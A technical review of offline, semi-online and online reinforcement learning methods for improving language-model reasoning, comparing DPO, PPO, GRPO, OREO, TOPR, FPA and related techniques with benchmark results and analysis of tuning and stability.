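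With only a few answers per prompt, the equation doesn't determine V. On the hard prompt, V = 0.25 with implicit rewards of 0.75 and −0.25 satisfies it, but so does V = 2 with implicit rewards of −1 and −2. InfoNCA also allows the implicit rewards for a prompt to shift together, and in OREO only the KL penalty and the starting point limit how far they shift.

A*-PO removes this freedom by estimating V before training. In *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025) sample eight answers per prompt from the reference model and estimate V as β times the log of the average of exp(r/β). They then train r̂ towards r − V with a squared error. NCA would need an outside estimate of the normaliser like this one to learn from lone answers. Only the estimation of V is offline, because the policy then trains on one fresh answer per prompt.

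### How OREO compared with DPO and KTO

Wang and colleagues sampled answers to the GSM8K and MATH training problems and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model on them. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Training | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, MATH | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 73.5 | 47.5 | 82.9 | 46.8 |
| Fine-tuning on correct samples | 74.9 | 50.3 | 83.6 | 47.2 |
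| DPO | 74.4 | 49.2 | 82.4 | 47.2 |
| KTO | 73.4 | 48.3 | 82.5 | 46.9 |
| OREO | 77.3 | 52.5 | 85.9 | 49.2 |

They also trained a 2-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks in which the agent gets a reward only for finishing. In rooms that were not in the training data, OREO completed 79.1% of 134 tasks, DPO 69.4% and the supervised model 67.2%. In rooms from the training data, OREO reached 80.7% and DPO 64.3%, but fine-tuning on successful attempts alone reached 79.3%. Learning from failures therefore seems to have helped mainly in new rooms.

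Part of OREO's lead may come from its data, because DPO could use only mixed groups while OREO could also train on one-sided ones. Another part probably comes from the token-level values. Wang and colleagues found that a version using V only at the start of the answer, where it serves only the same purpose as DPO's subtraction, did worse on mathematics than the full method.

The baselines were probably weak as well. On the smaller model, the learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁶ for OREO, 5 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO and 5 × 10⁻⁸ for KTO, although KTO's developers recommend a higher rate. KTO's scores barely differ from the supervised model's, as one would expect if training hardly changed the model.

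### Policy gradients on fixed answers

A simpler approach, which needs no value network or comparison between answers, rewards correct answers with +1 and incorrect ones with −1, and adjusts each answer's log-probability accordingly. This is REINFORCE, the oldest policy-gradient method, and on fixed data it can destroy the model. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) explain in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that the objective has no upper limit, because it keeps increasing as an incorrect answer's log-probability falls towards minus infinity. On-policy training largely avoids this problem because the model rarely samples answers that have become improbable, whereas training on a fixed dataset keeps returning to them.

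TOPR multiplies the gradient of each incorrect answer by min(π/μ, 1), where π is the answer's probability under the model being trained and μ is its probability under the model that generated it. If an incorrect answer has become a tenth as likely, its gradient is multiplied by 0.1. Correct answers keep their full weight, so the model can still learn quickly from those to which it assigns a low probability.

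Le Roux and colleagues compared four methods on the same fixed samples, 16 answers from Llama 3 8B to each GSM8K training problem. Plain REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, ending with mostly unusable output. PPO soon stopped improving because clipping removed the gradient from most answers. DPO did better than both, and TOPR did best. The PPO result is weak evidence about how PPO performs in normal use, where it gets new samples every few updates, but it shows how much PPO relies on those new samples.

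Incorrect answers contributed a lot to TOPR's result. Training on correct answers alone was stable but gave substantially lower accuracy. When Le Roux and colleagues varied the weight of correct and incorrect answers, accuracy peaked with correct answers at 10–20% of the total and fell markedly above 50%. In a later experiment with repeated rounds of sampling, they kept one correct answer per problem and filled the rest of the dataset with incorrect ones. GSM8K accuracy reached 79.6%, against 75.4% with uniform sampling. TOPR can use groups with no correct answer, but these tests don't separate the contribution of those groups from that of incorrect answers in mixed groups.

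### Future Policy Approximation

Lu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5*, restrain incorrect answers in another way. They maximise the average of R · π(y|x)^(1/|y|), where R is +1 or −1 and |y| is the number of tokens. The exponent turns the answer's probability into the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The gradient for one answer is

(1/|y|) · R · π(y|x)^(1/|y|) · ∇log π(y|x)

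so among incorrect answers of equal length, one with a mean token probability of 0.2 gets a quarter of the weight of one at 0.8.

*Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* argues that this brake works too late, because by the time an incorrect answer is improbable, training has already suppressed the steps it shares with correct ones, through the same gradient entanglement that affects DPO. On MATH, the updates from correct and incorrect answers opposed each other much more than on film reviews or chat data, and the incorrect answers had larger gradients. In a long run with the plain objective, the probabilities of both correct and incorrect answers kept falling, and accuracy dropped sharply around step 14,000.

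Future Policy Approximation (FPA) sets the weight using a forecast of the policy instead of the current one. For each token the forecast is

π̂ ∝ π^(1+λ) · π_ref^(−λ)

rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. It continues the movement from the reference model to the current policy, and λ sets how far. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, each with a probability of 0.5 in the reference model, and training has lowered one to 0.4. With λ = 2, its forecast is 0.23, so an incorrect answer containing it loses weight before the probability has actually fallen that far. The other token, now at 0.6, has a forecast of 0.77. The forecast changes only the weight, and the rest of the gradient still comes from the current policy.

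The forecast was fairly accurate in a direct test. The KL divergence between a model's states after 5,000 and 20,000 steps was 12.69, and extrapolating the earlier state with λ = 2 reduced the divergence to 0.67.

The mathematics experiments used two Qwen base models and an instruction-tuned Llama model. Each sampled eight answers to the 12,000 MATH training problems. FPA needs no pairs, but these runs discarded every group that was all correct or all incorrect, as Lu and colleagues also did. They therefore compare losses on mixed groups and don't show whether one-sided groups are useful. The table gives average accuracy over seven sets of mathematics benchmarks:

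| Training | Qwen3 4B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8 | 43.6 | 29.6 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 40.8 | 45.7 | 29.0 |
| DPO | 47.9 | 45.6 | 29.7 |
| DPO with a likelihood term | 45.3 | 45.7 | 29.5 |
| DPO-Positive | 44.9 | 47.2 | 25.0 |
| KTO | 46.2 | 46.4 | 29.3 |
| A*-PO, offline version | 44.8 | 46.0 | 29.6 |
| Plain offline policy gradient | 46.3 | 47.4 | 29.7 |
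| FPA | 51.8 | 49.4 | 30.9 |

FPA scored highest with all three models. Its lead on Qwen3 4B persisted over three random seeds, with averages of 50.9 for FPA, 47.0 for DPO and 46.7 for the plain policy gradient. On three code benchmarks, also over three seeds, the lead was much smaller, with 41.6 for FPA, 40.2 for DPO and 40.9 for the plain policy gradient.

Among the other losses, those that need no pairs have no consistent advantage. KTO and the plain policy gradient do worse than DPO on Qwen3 4B but better on Qwen2.5-Math 7B. The two DPO variants that keep the correct answer probable also have no consistent advantage. Both do worse than DPO on Qwen3 4B, and DPO-Positive makes the Llama model worse. Keeping correct answers probable may be necessary for large gains, but these results suggest it isn't sufficient.

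Most of FPA's benefit seems to come from limiting how strongly training pushes the model away from incorrect answers, although the forecast has to cover both correct and incorrect ones. Using the forecast only for incorrect answers gave 47.9 on Qwen3 4B, and using it only for correct ones made the model collapse to 18.6. Adding a KL penalty to the plain objective gave 48.4, so ordinary regularisation recovered part of the gain. Halving the penalty on incorrect answers did not help (45.1).

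### DPO's learning rate

DPO's score of 47.9 in this comparison depended on the right learning rate. The same study trained Qwen3 4B at four rates with both DPO and the plain policy gradient:

| Learning rate | DPO | Plain offline policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.9 | 39.5 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 39.2 | 43.8 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 47.9 | 46.3 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 34.6 | 36.8 |

The untrained model scored 38.8. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, DPO barely improves the model and trails the plain policy gradient by 4.6 points. At 5 × 10⁻⁶, DPO leads by 1.6 points, but at 10⁻⁵ it leaves the model worse than before training. DPO's scores at 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁶ differ by 8.7 points, more than twice FPA's lead over well-tuned DPO. Testing DPO at only one learning rate, or at a rate copied from chat training, can therefore produce almost any ranking.

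This makes OREO's lead over DPO hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues trained DPO at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for one pass in batches of 128. Training at that rate had almost no effect here, even with up to three passes in batches of 64. The best rate may differ between the models, but tuning DPO could plausibly close much of the gap of about three points.

The Eurus runs and those of Chen and colleagues also used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, but DPO harmed those models, which too little training can't explain. A lower rate or earlier stopping might have helped, so light tuning can leave DPO with either too little training or too much. The useful rate depends on the model, the batch size and the number of updates, so each comparison needs its own sweep. Even this sweep covers only one model and varies β at only one learning rate.

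### Comparisons with online training

FPA is the only method here with a purely offline run compared directly with online ones. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* reports GRPO and DAPO runs with the same Qwen3 4B model, training problems and two GPUs. FPA reached 73% on MATH500 in about three hours, including one hour to generate the data, while DAPO took around 17 hours to reach the same accuracy. This result doesn't show which method would score higher after much longer training. Well-tuned DPO scored 69.4%, about four points below FPA. These models wrote at most 2,048 tokens per answer, far fewer than current reasoning models do.

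Lu and colleagues used the plain objective on a much stronger model with far longer answers. They first fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on DeepSeek-R1 solutions, then trained it on about 30,000 of its own answers to 6,068 hard problems. Accuracy rose from 85.7% to 90.9% on the 2024 AIME and from 84.2% to 85.6% on the 2025 AIME. They present this as a more stable alternative to GRPO but did not run GRPO from the same starting point. Their model beats Skywork-OR1-32B, which was trained online, but their fine-tuned model already did so before any reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show whether offline or online training is better. OREO and TOPR have no online baseline either.

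Brantley and colleagues ran PPO and GRPO alongside A*-PO on the MATH training problems. All three used fresh answers, so the comparison is about pairing. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 for three sizes of Qwen model:

| Method | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Hours of training, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 50.8 | 62.8 | |
| PPO | 57.0 | 65.8 | 74.4 | 20.5 |
| GRPO | 58.0 | 66.0 | 73.2 | 20.2 |
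| A*-PO | 57.8 | 66.2 | 76.2 | 11.0 |

A*-PO, which uses one new answer per prompt and a value estimated in advance, matched the other two in about half the time on the largest model. The accuracy differences are small, since 1.8 points on this test is nine problems. GRPO also had only two answers per prompt, so on average both answers were correct or both were incorrect in at least half of its groups. On harder competition problems with long answers, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 21.6% with A*-PO, 21.5% with PPO and 21.0% with GRPO, up from 15.2%.

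A*-PO did worse without fresh answers, trailing DPO by three points on Qwen3 4B in the FPA comparison. The offline and online results use different models and baselines, so they can't show how much of the weaker performance was due to stale data.

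## PPO against DPO on code and mathematics

The first large comparisons of PPO with DPO date from 2024 and used Llama 2 and related models. Current models score far higher, but most explanations for why online training tends to do better come from experiments from that period. In early 2025, researchers used a stronger mathematics model to compare PPO with a version of DPO that samples new pairs between rounds, and found that PPO's advantage largely disappeared.

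### Competition code

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, took Code Llama models that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning and trained them on two sets of competitive programming problems, APPS and CodeContests. Each problem comes with test cases, so a program could mark every answer. PPO's reward was 10 if the code passed all the tests and 0 otherwise.

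APPS has no ready-made pairs, so there they used iterative DPO. The model wrote five programs for each problem, and the tests showed which were correct. For many problems none of the five passed, and Xu and colleagues then took the correct answer from the dataset. The table gives the percentage of problems for which at least one of five programs passed, at the three levels of difficulty in APPS:

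| Model and method | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, supervised only | 30.0 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| 7B, iterative DPO | 20.9 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| 7B, PPO | 29.4 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| 13B, supervised only | 33.7 | 8.7 | 3.6 |
| 13B, iterative DPO | 33.0 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| 13B, PPO | 36.4 | 11.5 | 4.6 |
| 34B, supervised only | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| 34B, iterative DPO | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
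| 34B, PPO | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

Iterative DPO made every model worse at every difficulty level. PPO did slightly worse than supervised training at 7B, but it helped at 13B and more than doubled the 34B model's score on the hardest problems.

CodeContests supplies both correct and incorrect programs, so Xu and colleagues could also train DPO on fixed pairs. The 34B model generated 1,000 programs per problem and could submit ten that passed the public tests. It solved 15.2% of the problems after supervised training, 22.4% after PPO and 3.2% after iterative DPO. After one pass of DPO on the fixed pairs, it solved none, and much of its output was meaningless fragments of code.

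Whether PPO beat iterative DPO depended on how it was tuned. With a batch size of 64 and none of the refinements that Xu and colleagues recommend, PPO cut the 34B model's score on introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%, far below iterative DPO's 34.2%. Normalising the advantages brought the score back to 38.1%, and a larger batch raised it to 42.3%. Letting the reference model slowly follow the policy added the last two points.

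Xu and colleagues tuned DPO less thoroughly than PPO. They tried several batch sizes, and on APPS they varied β from 0.05 to 0.2, but the 13B model's average stayed between 12.0% and 12.6%. They report only one learning rate, 10⁻⁶, and the sweep on Qwen3 4B in the previous section showed that the learning rate can matter a lot. On code, they trained DPO for only one pass because its performance was deteriorating, while they trained PPO for 16 passes and kept the best checkpoint. Better tuning might have reduced the harm DPO did to the model, but DPO would have needed a large improvement to match PPO at 34B.

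### The same preference data for both methods

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on the same five sets of labelled preference pairs, which came mainly from general chat and web forums. Both methods started from Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2. DPO trained on the pairs directly. For PPO, a reward model trained on those pairs scored the policy's new answers to the same prompts, and no program checked any answers.

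In the table, the reasoning score is the average of the scores on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. The code score is the average over two sets of short Python problems, with ten attempts at each. Before preference training, the model scored 47.8 on reasoning and 45.1 on code.

| Preference data | Reasoning, DPO | Reasoning, PPO | Code, DPO | Code, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
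| StackExchange | 47.8 | 47.8 | 42.4 | 46.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 50.2 | 49.2 | 45.9 | 46.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 47.6 | 48.6 | 44.2 | 45.9 |
| Nectar | 45.8 | 51.2 | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 50.9 | 52.0 | 45.9 | 47.7 |

PPO beat DPO by an average of 1.3 points on reasoning and 2.9 on code, but DPO led by 2.5 on truthfulness. The reasoning lead comes almost entirely from the Nectar dataset and shrinks to 0.3 points without it. On code, DPO lowered the average by 1.6 points while PPO raised it by 1.3, so more than half of the gap comes from DPO's decline. DPO also did its worst damage on code in the 7B Eurus run.

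Ivison and colleagues found that PPO outperformed DPO by up to 2.5 points on mathematics alone. The quality of the reward model made a bigger difference. With UltraFeedback, PPO raised GSM8K accuracy from 46% to 53% using a 13-billion-parameter reward model and to 58% using a 70-billion-parameter one. When they also replaced the prompts with questions from GSM8K's training set, the best run reached 62%. PPO can use such questions without labelled answers, whereas DPO would first need someone to build preference pairs for them.

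This suggests that PPO would benefit further from a program that always marks mathematics answers correctly. But Ivison and colleagues noticed that the PPO models were far more likely than the DPO models to write out their steps on mathematics problems, and they suggest that this explains some of the improvement. That part of the gain may not carry over to current reasoning models, which already reason at length.

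PPO was also much slower. Training on UltraFeedback took three days, plus about ten hours for the reward model, against nine hours for DPO.

### Sampling new pairs between rounds

Iterative DPO keeps the DPO loss but refreshes the data. In each round, the current model answers the training prompts, a checker or reward model turns the answers into preference pairs, and the model trains on them with DPO. This is a coarse form of semi-online training, with hundreds or thousands of updates between refreshes.

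In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) applied iterative DPO to Llama 2 70B Chat. For GSM8K, the model wrote 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems, and they made ten pairs per problem, each with a correct and an incorrect solution. They added the dataset's own solution to the correct ones so that problems the model always failed could still supply pairs. Their loss includes the likelihood term on the correct answer discussed earlier, and each round uses the previous round's model as its reference.

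| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 12.5 | 77.8 |
| Fine-tuning on correct samples | 65.2 | 16.8 | 79.8 |
| Plain DPO, one round | 61.8 | 12.4 | 82.8 |
| DPO with likelihood term, round 1 | 73.1 | 17.7 | 84.8 |
| Round 2 | 78.0 | 19.9 | 86.2 |
| Round 3 | 81.1 | 20.8 | 86.7 |
| Round 4 | 81.6 | – | – |

Pang and colleagues tested whether the later gains came simply from more data by running a single round on GSM8K with twice as many pairs. It reached 74.8%, compared with 78.0% after two rounds. The fresh answers in the second round most likely explain the difference, but that round also started with a new reference model, which lets the policy move further from the original model.

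Pairs became harder to find as the model improved, because a question that the model always answers correctly provides no incorrect answer to pair with a correct one. On ARC, the number of usable pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third. On GSM8K, Pang and colleagues made the sampling more random in the later rounds in the hope of getting enough incorrect answers.

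More rounds do not always help. In the Step-KTO experiment, accuracy with the same loss peaked after one round. Pang and colleagues did not run PPO, so their results show that resampling helps, but not how close it comes to fully online training.

### Iterative DPO and PPO on Qwen2.5-Math

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, prompted several groups to train the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math base model with a checker as the only source of reward. For iterative DPO, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) sampled several answers to each problem and paired the highest-reward answer with the lowest-reward one. The resulting model in RLHFlow's *Online-DPO-R1* scored 26.7% on the 2024 AIME, 76.8% on MATH500, 62.5% on AMC, 30.5% on Minerva Math and 37.9% on OlympiadBench. The developers also trained the same base model with PPO, and in the model card they describe the iterative DPO results as comparable.

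Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, made a closer comparison with an existing reinforcement learning run. They trained a model with six rounds of DPO on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to about 8,000 of the harder MATH training problems. The model averaged 48.2% on five benchmarks. SimpleRL-Zero, which Zeng, Huang and colleagues had trained with PPO from the same base model and on problems from the same part of MATH, averaged 48.8%.

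The two models are tied, because solving one more of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME would raise a five-benchmark average by 0.67 points, which is more than the whole difference between them. *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025) ranks the same two models in the opposite order, with iterative DPO at 46.9% and SimpleRL-Zero at 45.7%. The difference in hardware was much clearer. Tu and colleagues needed one 80 GB GPU, while SimpleRL-Zero took a day and a half on 32 H100s.

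The tie may owe a lot to the base model. Tu and colleagues also tried a single round of DPO on three general-purpose models, using pairs marked by the final answer. They report the average over four mathematics benchmarks:

| Base model | Before | After one round of DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.7 | 63.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 49.0 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.4 | 25.7 |

After DPO, the larger Qwen model's single-answer accuracy on MATH500 rose from 64.2% to 74.2%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts barely changed, from 87.8% to 87.6%. DPO had mostly made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve. If most of the available improvement is of this kind, iterative DPO and PPO could both achieve it, and comparing them on such a model would not show which method is better at learning to solve new problems.

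Code Llama, by contrast, failed most APPS problems even after repeated attempts, so many of its pairs combined a correct solution from the dataset with one of the model's own failures. Correct answers from an outside source lowered accuracy in Lin and Han's experiment, so these pairs may have contributed to iterative DPO's poor results on code. They can't be the whole explanation, since Pang and colleagues also used solutions from the dataset and saw large gains, although their loss included the extra likelihood term.

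### Coverage of the fixed data

Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's failures to answers that the training data do not cover. They prove that any policy PPO can find through a reward model learned from a set of pairs also minimises the DPO loss on those pairs, but so do some policies that PPO cannot find. Suppose there are three possible answers. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never writes C, and the only training pair prefers A to B. The DPO loss reaches its minimum when B's probability is zero, however the rest is split between A and C, so a policy that writes A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time minimises it. PPO would never produce this policy, because the KL penalty for writing C is infinite.

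The example exaggerates the difference, because no real language model gives an answer a probability of exactly zero. But the weakness it illustrates also lets implicit rewards drift downwards under InfoNCA, as probability shifts to answers outside the data. Online training corrects this shift when the model samples C and receives a low score for it. This works best when a program gives the score, because a learned reward model may overrate unfamiliar answers.

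In a test on code, Xu and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned reference model with the pretrained Code Llama 13B, whose outputs are less similar to the training data. DPO's average score on APPS fell from 12.8% to 0.24%, while PPO's fell only from 15.1% to 13.8%. DPO evidently needs a reference model that already writes answers like those in the preference pairs.

They also tested the poor-coverage explanation on SafeRLHF, a set of chat answers labelled for safety and helpfulness. DPO produced safe answers 55.4% of the time. Supervised training on the dataset's safe answers before DPO raised this to 71.8%, and three rounds of iterative DPO then raised it to 99.9%, level with PPO's 99.5%. The iterative model was still much less helpful than PPO's. On CodeContests, sampling new answers raised DPO's score only from zero to 3.2%, far below the 15.2% the model scored before DPO. Poor coverage can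 thus explain why DPO collapses on fixed pairs, but addressing it was not enough to make DPO work on hard coding problems.

*Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms* (Tang et al., 2024) examined coverage alongside several other explanations for the gap. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could explain it alone, and it remained when Tang and colleagues changed the loss or used larger models. The models trained offline were better at judging which of two answers was preferable but worse at writing good answers. These were general preference tasks without a checker. Yuan and colleagues saw something similar on mathematics, where DPO gave them their best reward model but the model it trained was their worst at solving problems.

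Ivison and colleagues also ran a small test of how PPO performs when some answers come from an older version of the model. They normally sampled answers to 64 prompts and made one update. When they sampled answers to 512 prompts and made eight updates, the last update used answers from a model seven updates old. The average over all their benchmarks fell from 61.7 to 61.1, and training took 12 hours instead of 60. Slightly stale answers therefore did little harm, at least on a mainly chat-oriented set of tests.

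### Learning from the model's own mistakes

Tajwar and colleagues (2024) offer a different explanation in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. They find that it helps to sample from the current model and to use a loss that lowers the probability of bad answers instead of only imitating good ones. According to Ivison and colleagues' summary, both matter most when the best answers are far from what the model usually writes.

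Wrong answers used in training should come from the current model, because training against a mistake has more effect when the model makes it often. If the model takes a certain wrong approach to a problem in 20% of its attempts, training against that approach frees up to 20 percentage points of probability, some of which can go to correct solutions. Training against a mistake copied from another model, which this one would make once in a thousand attempts, frees at most 0.1 points. The model's typical mistakes also change during training, so a fixed set of wrong answers becomes less useful over time.

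Tajwar and colleagues ran their full-scale tests on chat data, but Pang and colleagues' GSM8K results support both parts of the explanation. Fine-tuning on only the correct samples gave 65.2% accuracy, while one round of training with their loss, which also uses the incorrect samples, gave 73.1%. Fine-tuning made the incorrect answers more probable along with the correct ones, as in Lin and Han's experiment. The further gain from a second round is evidence that fresh samples help, though the reservation about the reference model applies here too.

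### A judge that is easier to learn than a policy

The advantage of PPO over DPO in Ivison and colleagues' experiments is puzzling because PPO's reward model was trained only on the same preference pairs as DPO. Scoring new answers with that model therefore cannot add information that the pairs did not contain.

Swamy and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. Recognising a good answer is often simpler than producing one, so a modest number of preference pairs may be enough to learn a good reward model but too few to learn a good policy directly. Online training then only has to search among policies that score well under the reward model, a much smaller set than the policies DPO could reach. On this argument, online training should have no advantage on tasks where producing an answer is as easy as checking it.

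Their experiments used summarisation and learned reward models. Mathematics and code with a checker fit the premise better, since comparing a number with an answer key requires no learning. But the puzzle does not arise there, because running the tests on a new program yields a label that was not in the original data. Online training therefore has more information than offline training, as well as an easier search.

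Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tested how much of the gap comes from having a separate judge. They relabelled the pairs in HH-RLHF, a chat dataset, with a larger reward model that served as the ground truth. They then trained two judges from the same Pythia model (2.8 billion parameters in the main comparison): an ordinary reward model, which outputs a single score, and DPO's implicit reward. The ordinary reward model came closer to the true preference probabilities and was better at picking the best and worst of several new answers.

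Their method, DP3O, passes this knowledge to an offline policy without sampling any new answers. It trains the reward model first and then runs DPO with softer labels. Where DPO uses a label of 1 for the preferred answer, DP3O uses

α + (1 − α) · p̂

where p̂ is the reward model's probability that this answer is better and α sets how much weight the original label keeps. With α at 0.5 and p̂ at 0.7, the label is 0.85. Like InfoNCA's soft labels, this gives the gap between the two implicit rewards a finite target.

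| Method | Average win rate (%) | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3 | 1.22 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 1.39 |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7 | 1.71 |

The win rate averages two comparisons, one with the starting model's answers and one with the dataset's preferred answers. DP3O closes half of the gap between DPO and iterative DPO on this measure and about a third on the true reward. A better judge therefore seems to explain a substantial part of iterative DPO's advantage, and new answers, which DP3O never uses, probably explain the rest.

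Iterative DPO depended more on the quality of its judge. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 45% of the preference labels, its win rate fell to 11.3%, against 37.6% for ordinary DPO and 39.9% for DP3O. Each round trained on the reward model's mistakes as if they were correct. A reliable checker removes this danger in mathematics, but in code, a test suite that passes faulty programs could reintroduce it.

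DP3O is unlikely to help much where answers are either right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues prove that soft labels make the training loss less noisy, but this benefit disappears when every true preference probability is 0 or 1, as it is when a program pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one. Their mathematics scores come from models trained on UltraFeedback, where the labels are matters of opinion. DPO lowered a Llama 3 8B model's accuracy on GSM8K from 46.3% to 38.7%, while DP3O lowered it to 43.3%. A Mistral 7B model fell from 28.1% to 21.8% with DPO and to 23.5% with DP3O.

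## Offline, semi-online and online DPO against GRPO

The iterative DPO runs in the previous section resampled answers only after hundreds or thousands of updates, whereas PPO and GRPO usually resample after a few at most. Lanchantin and colleagues, at Meta, tested the range in between by training the same model with the DPO loss at several resampling rates and comparing the results with GRPO. This separates the effect of fresh answers from that of the loss much better than comparing offline DPO with PPO does.

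### The Meta experiment

Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on problems from NuminaMath, a public collection with reference answers. They removed proofs, which a program cannot grade by matching answers, and multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right without sound reasoning. They also removed synthetic problems, whose reference answers may be wrong. This left 261,440 problems, from which they set aside 1,980 for validation and 1,980 for testing.

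For each prompt, DPO trained on a random correct answer and a random incorrect one, and it skipped prompts whose answers were all correct or all incorrect. The sampling model received the latest weights every s updates. With 64 prompts per batch, it answered 6,400 prompts between refreshes at s = 100. GRPO used groups of eight answers and ran only at s = 1, because Lanchantin and colleagues considered its behaviour on older answers too poorly understood.

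The table gives accuracy in percent, with errors in brackets:

| Training | MATH500 | NuminaMath test set | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 (1.6) | 33.9 (0.6) | 23.7 (5.2) |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 (1.6) | 36.4 (0.6) | 28.8 (7.0) |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 (1.2) | 39.3 (0.4) | 35.1 (5.3) |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 (1.1) | 39.4 (0.5) | 31.4 (4.3) |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 (1.2) | 39.6 (0.5) | 32.9 (5.2) |
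| GRPO, s = 1 | 58.1 (1.3) | 38.8 (0.5) | 33.6 (5.1) |

Offline DPO raised scores by 6.3 points on MATH500 and 2.5 on the NuminaMath test set, only about half of online DPO's gains of 11.3 and 5.7. The four runs trained on fresher answers are within 1.7 points of each other on MATH500 and 0.8 on NuminaMath. With only 40 problems, AMC23 has errors of about five points, which are too large to rank these four runs or show reliably that offline DPO is worse. The errors are based on 50 sampled solutions per problem and don't include variation between training runs.

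On this evidence, refreshing the sampling model every 100 updates works as well as refreshing it after every update, although semi-online DPO fell behind in a later test described in the next section. Refreshing less often is useful because many machines can generate the answers for the next 100 updates in parallel, without waiting for new weights.

The mathematics runs also differed in their reference model, which Lanchantin and colleagues kept fixed for offline DPO but updated along with the sampling model for semi-online and online DPO. As with iterative DPO, part of the five-point gap between offline and online DPO may therefore come from the newer reference.

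Their chat experiments avoid this problem because the reference stayed fixed throughout. The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A reward model scored the answers, and DPO trained on the best and worst answers to each prompt. On AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as the judge, the length-controlled win rate was 32.0% before training and 39.4% after offline DPO. It reached 61.1% with semi-online DPO (s = 10), 62.8% with online DPO and 59.1% with GRPO. Fresh answers therefore helped a great deal even with a fixed reference. Answers also grew longer during training, and some of the gain may reflect the reward model's bias towards long answers, although the benchmark corrects for length.

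Gains on chat did not carry over to math, nor did gains on math carry over to chat. Online DPO on chat prompts alone lowered MATH500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. A model trained on chat and math prompts together reached 57.3% on MATH500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval 2.

### Keeping online DPO stable

DPO training often diverged suddenly. Lanchantin and colleagues found that this happened less when they raised epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser. Adam changes each parameter by

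learning rate × m / ( √v + ε )

where m is a running average of the parameter's gradient and v a running average of its square. When ε is tiny, the step stays close to its full size even if the gradient has almost vanished and consists mostly of noise. Suppose m and √v are both 10⁻⁶. The step is then 99% of the learning rate with ε at 10⁻⁸, but only 1% with ε at 10⁻⁴, the value they used for mathematics. They suggest this as a possible explanation for the improvement. A larger epsilon also slows training, which a higher learning rate or looser gradient clipping can offset.

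Online DPO on mathematics failed in a second way when the reference model stayed fixed. Answers became extremely short, and the reward on validation problems dropped. Answer lengths had two peaks, one very short and one very long, and early in training the shorter answers were more often correct. Lanchantin and colleagues think this contributed to the collapse, because a model that learns to favour shorter answers can end up writing only very short ones. When they refreshed the reference model, answers gradually became longer.

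The choice of reference affects DPO more than GRPO because DPO measures the gap between two answers relative to that reference. As the gap widens, the factor σ( r̂⁻ − r̂⁺ ) in DPO's gradient shrinks. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026) find in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* that, for a single pair and a fixed reference, the gap grows without limit, but only in proportion to the logarithm of training time. Refreshing the reference resets every implicit reward to zero and the factor to 0.5.

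GRPO uses the reference only in a separate KL penalty. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports a consistent pattern with a different loss, GGPO, whose training target also depends on the reference. Keeping the reference fixed lowered GGPO's accuracy by 13.6 points and left GRPO's essentially unchanged.

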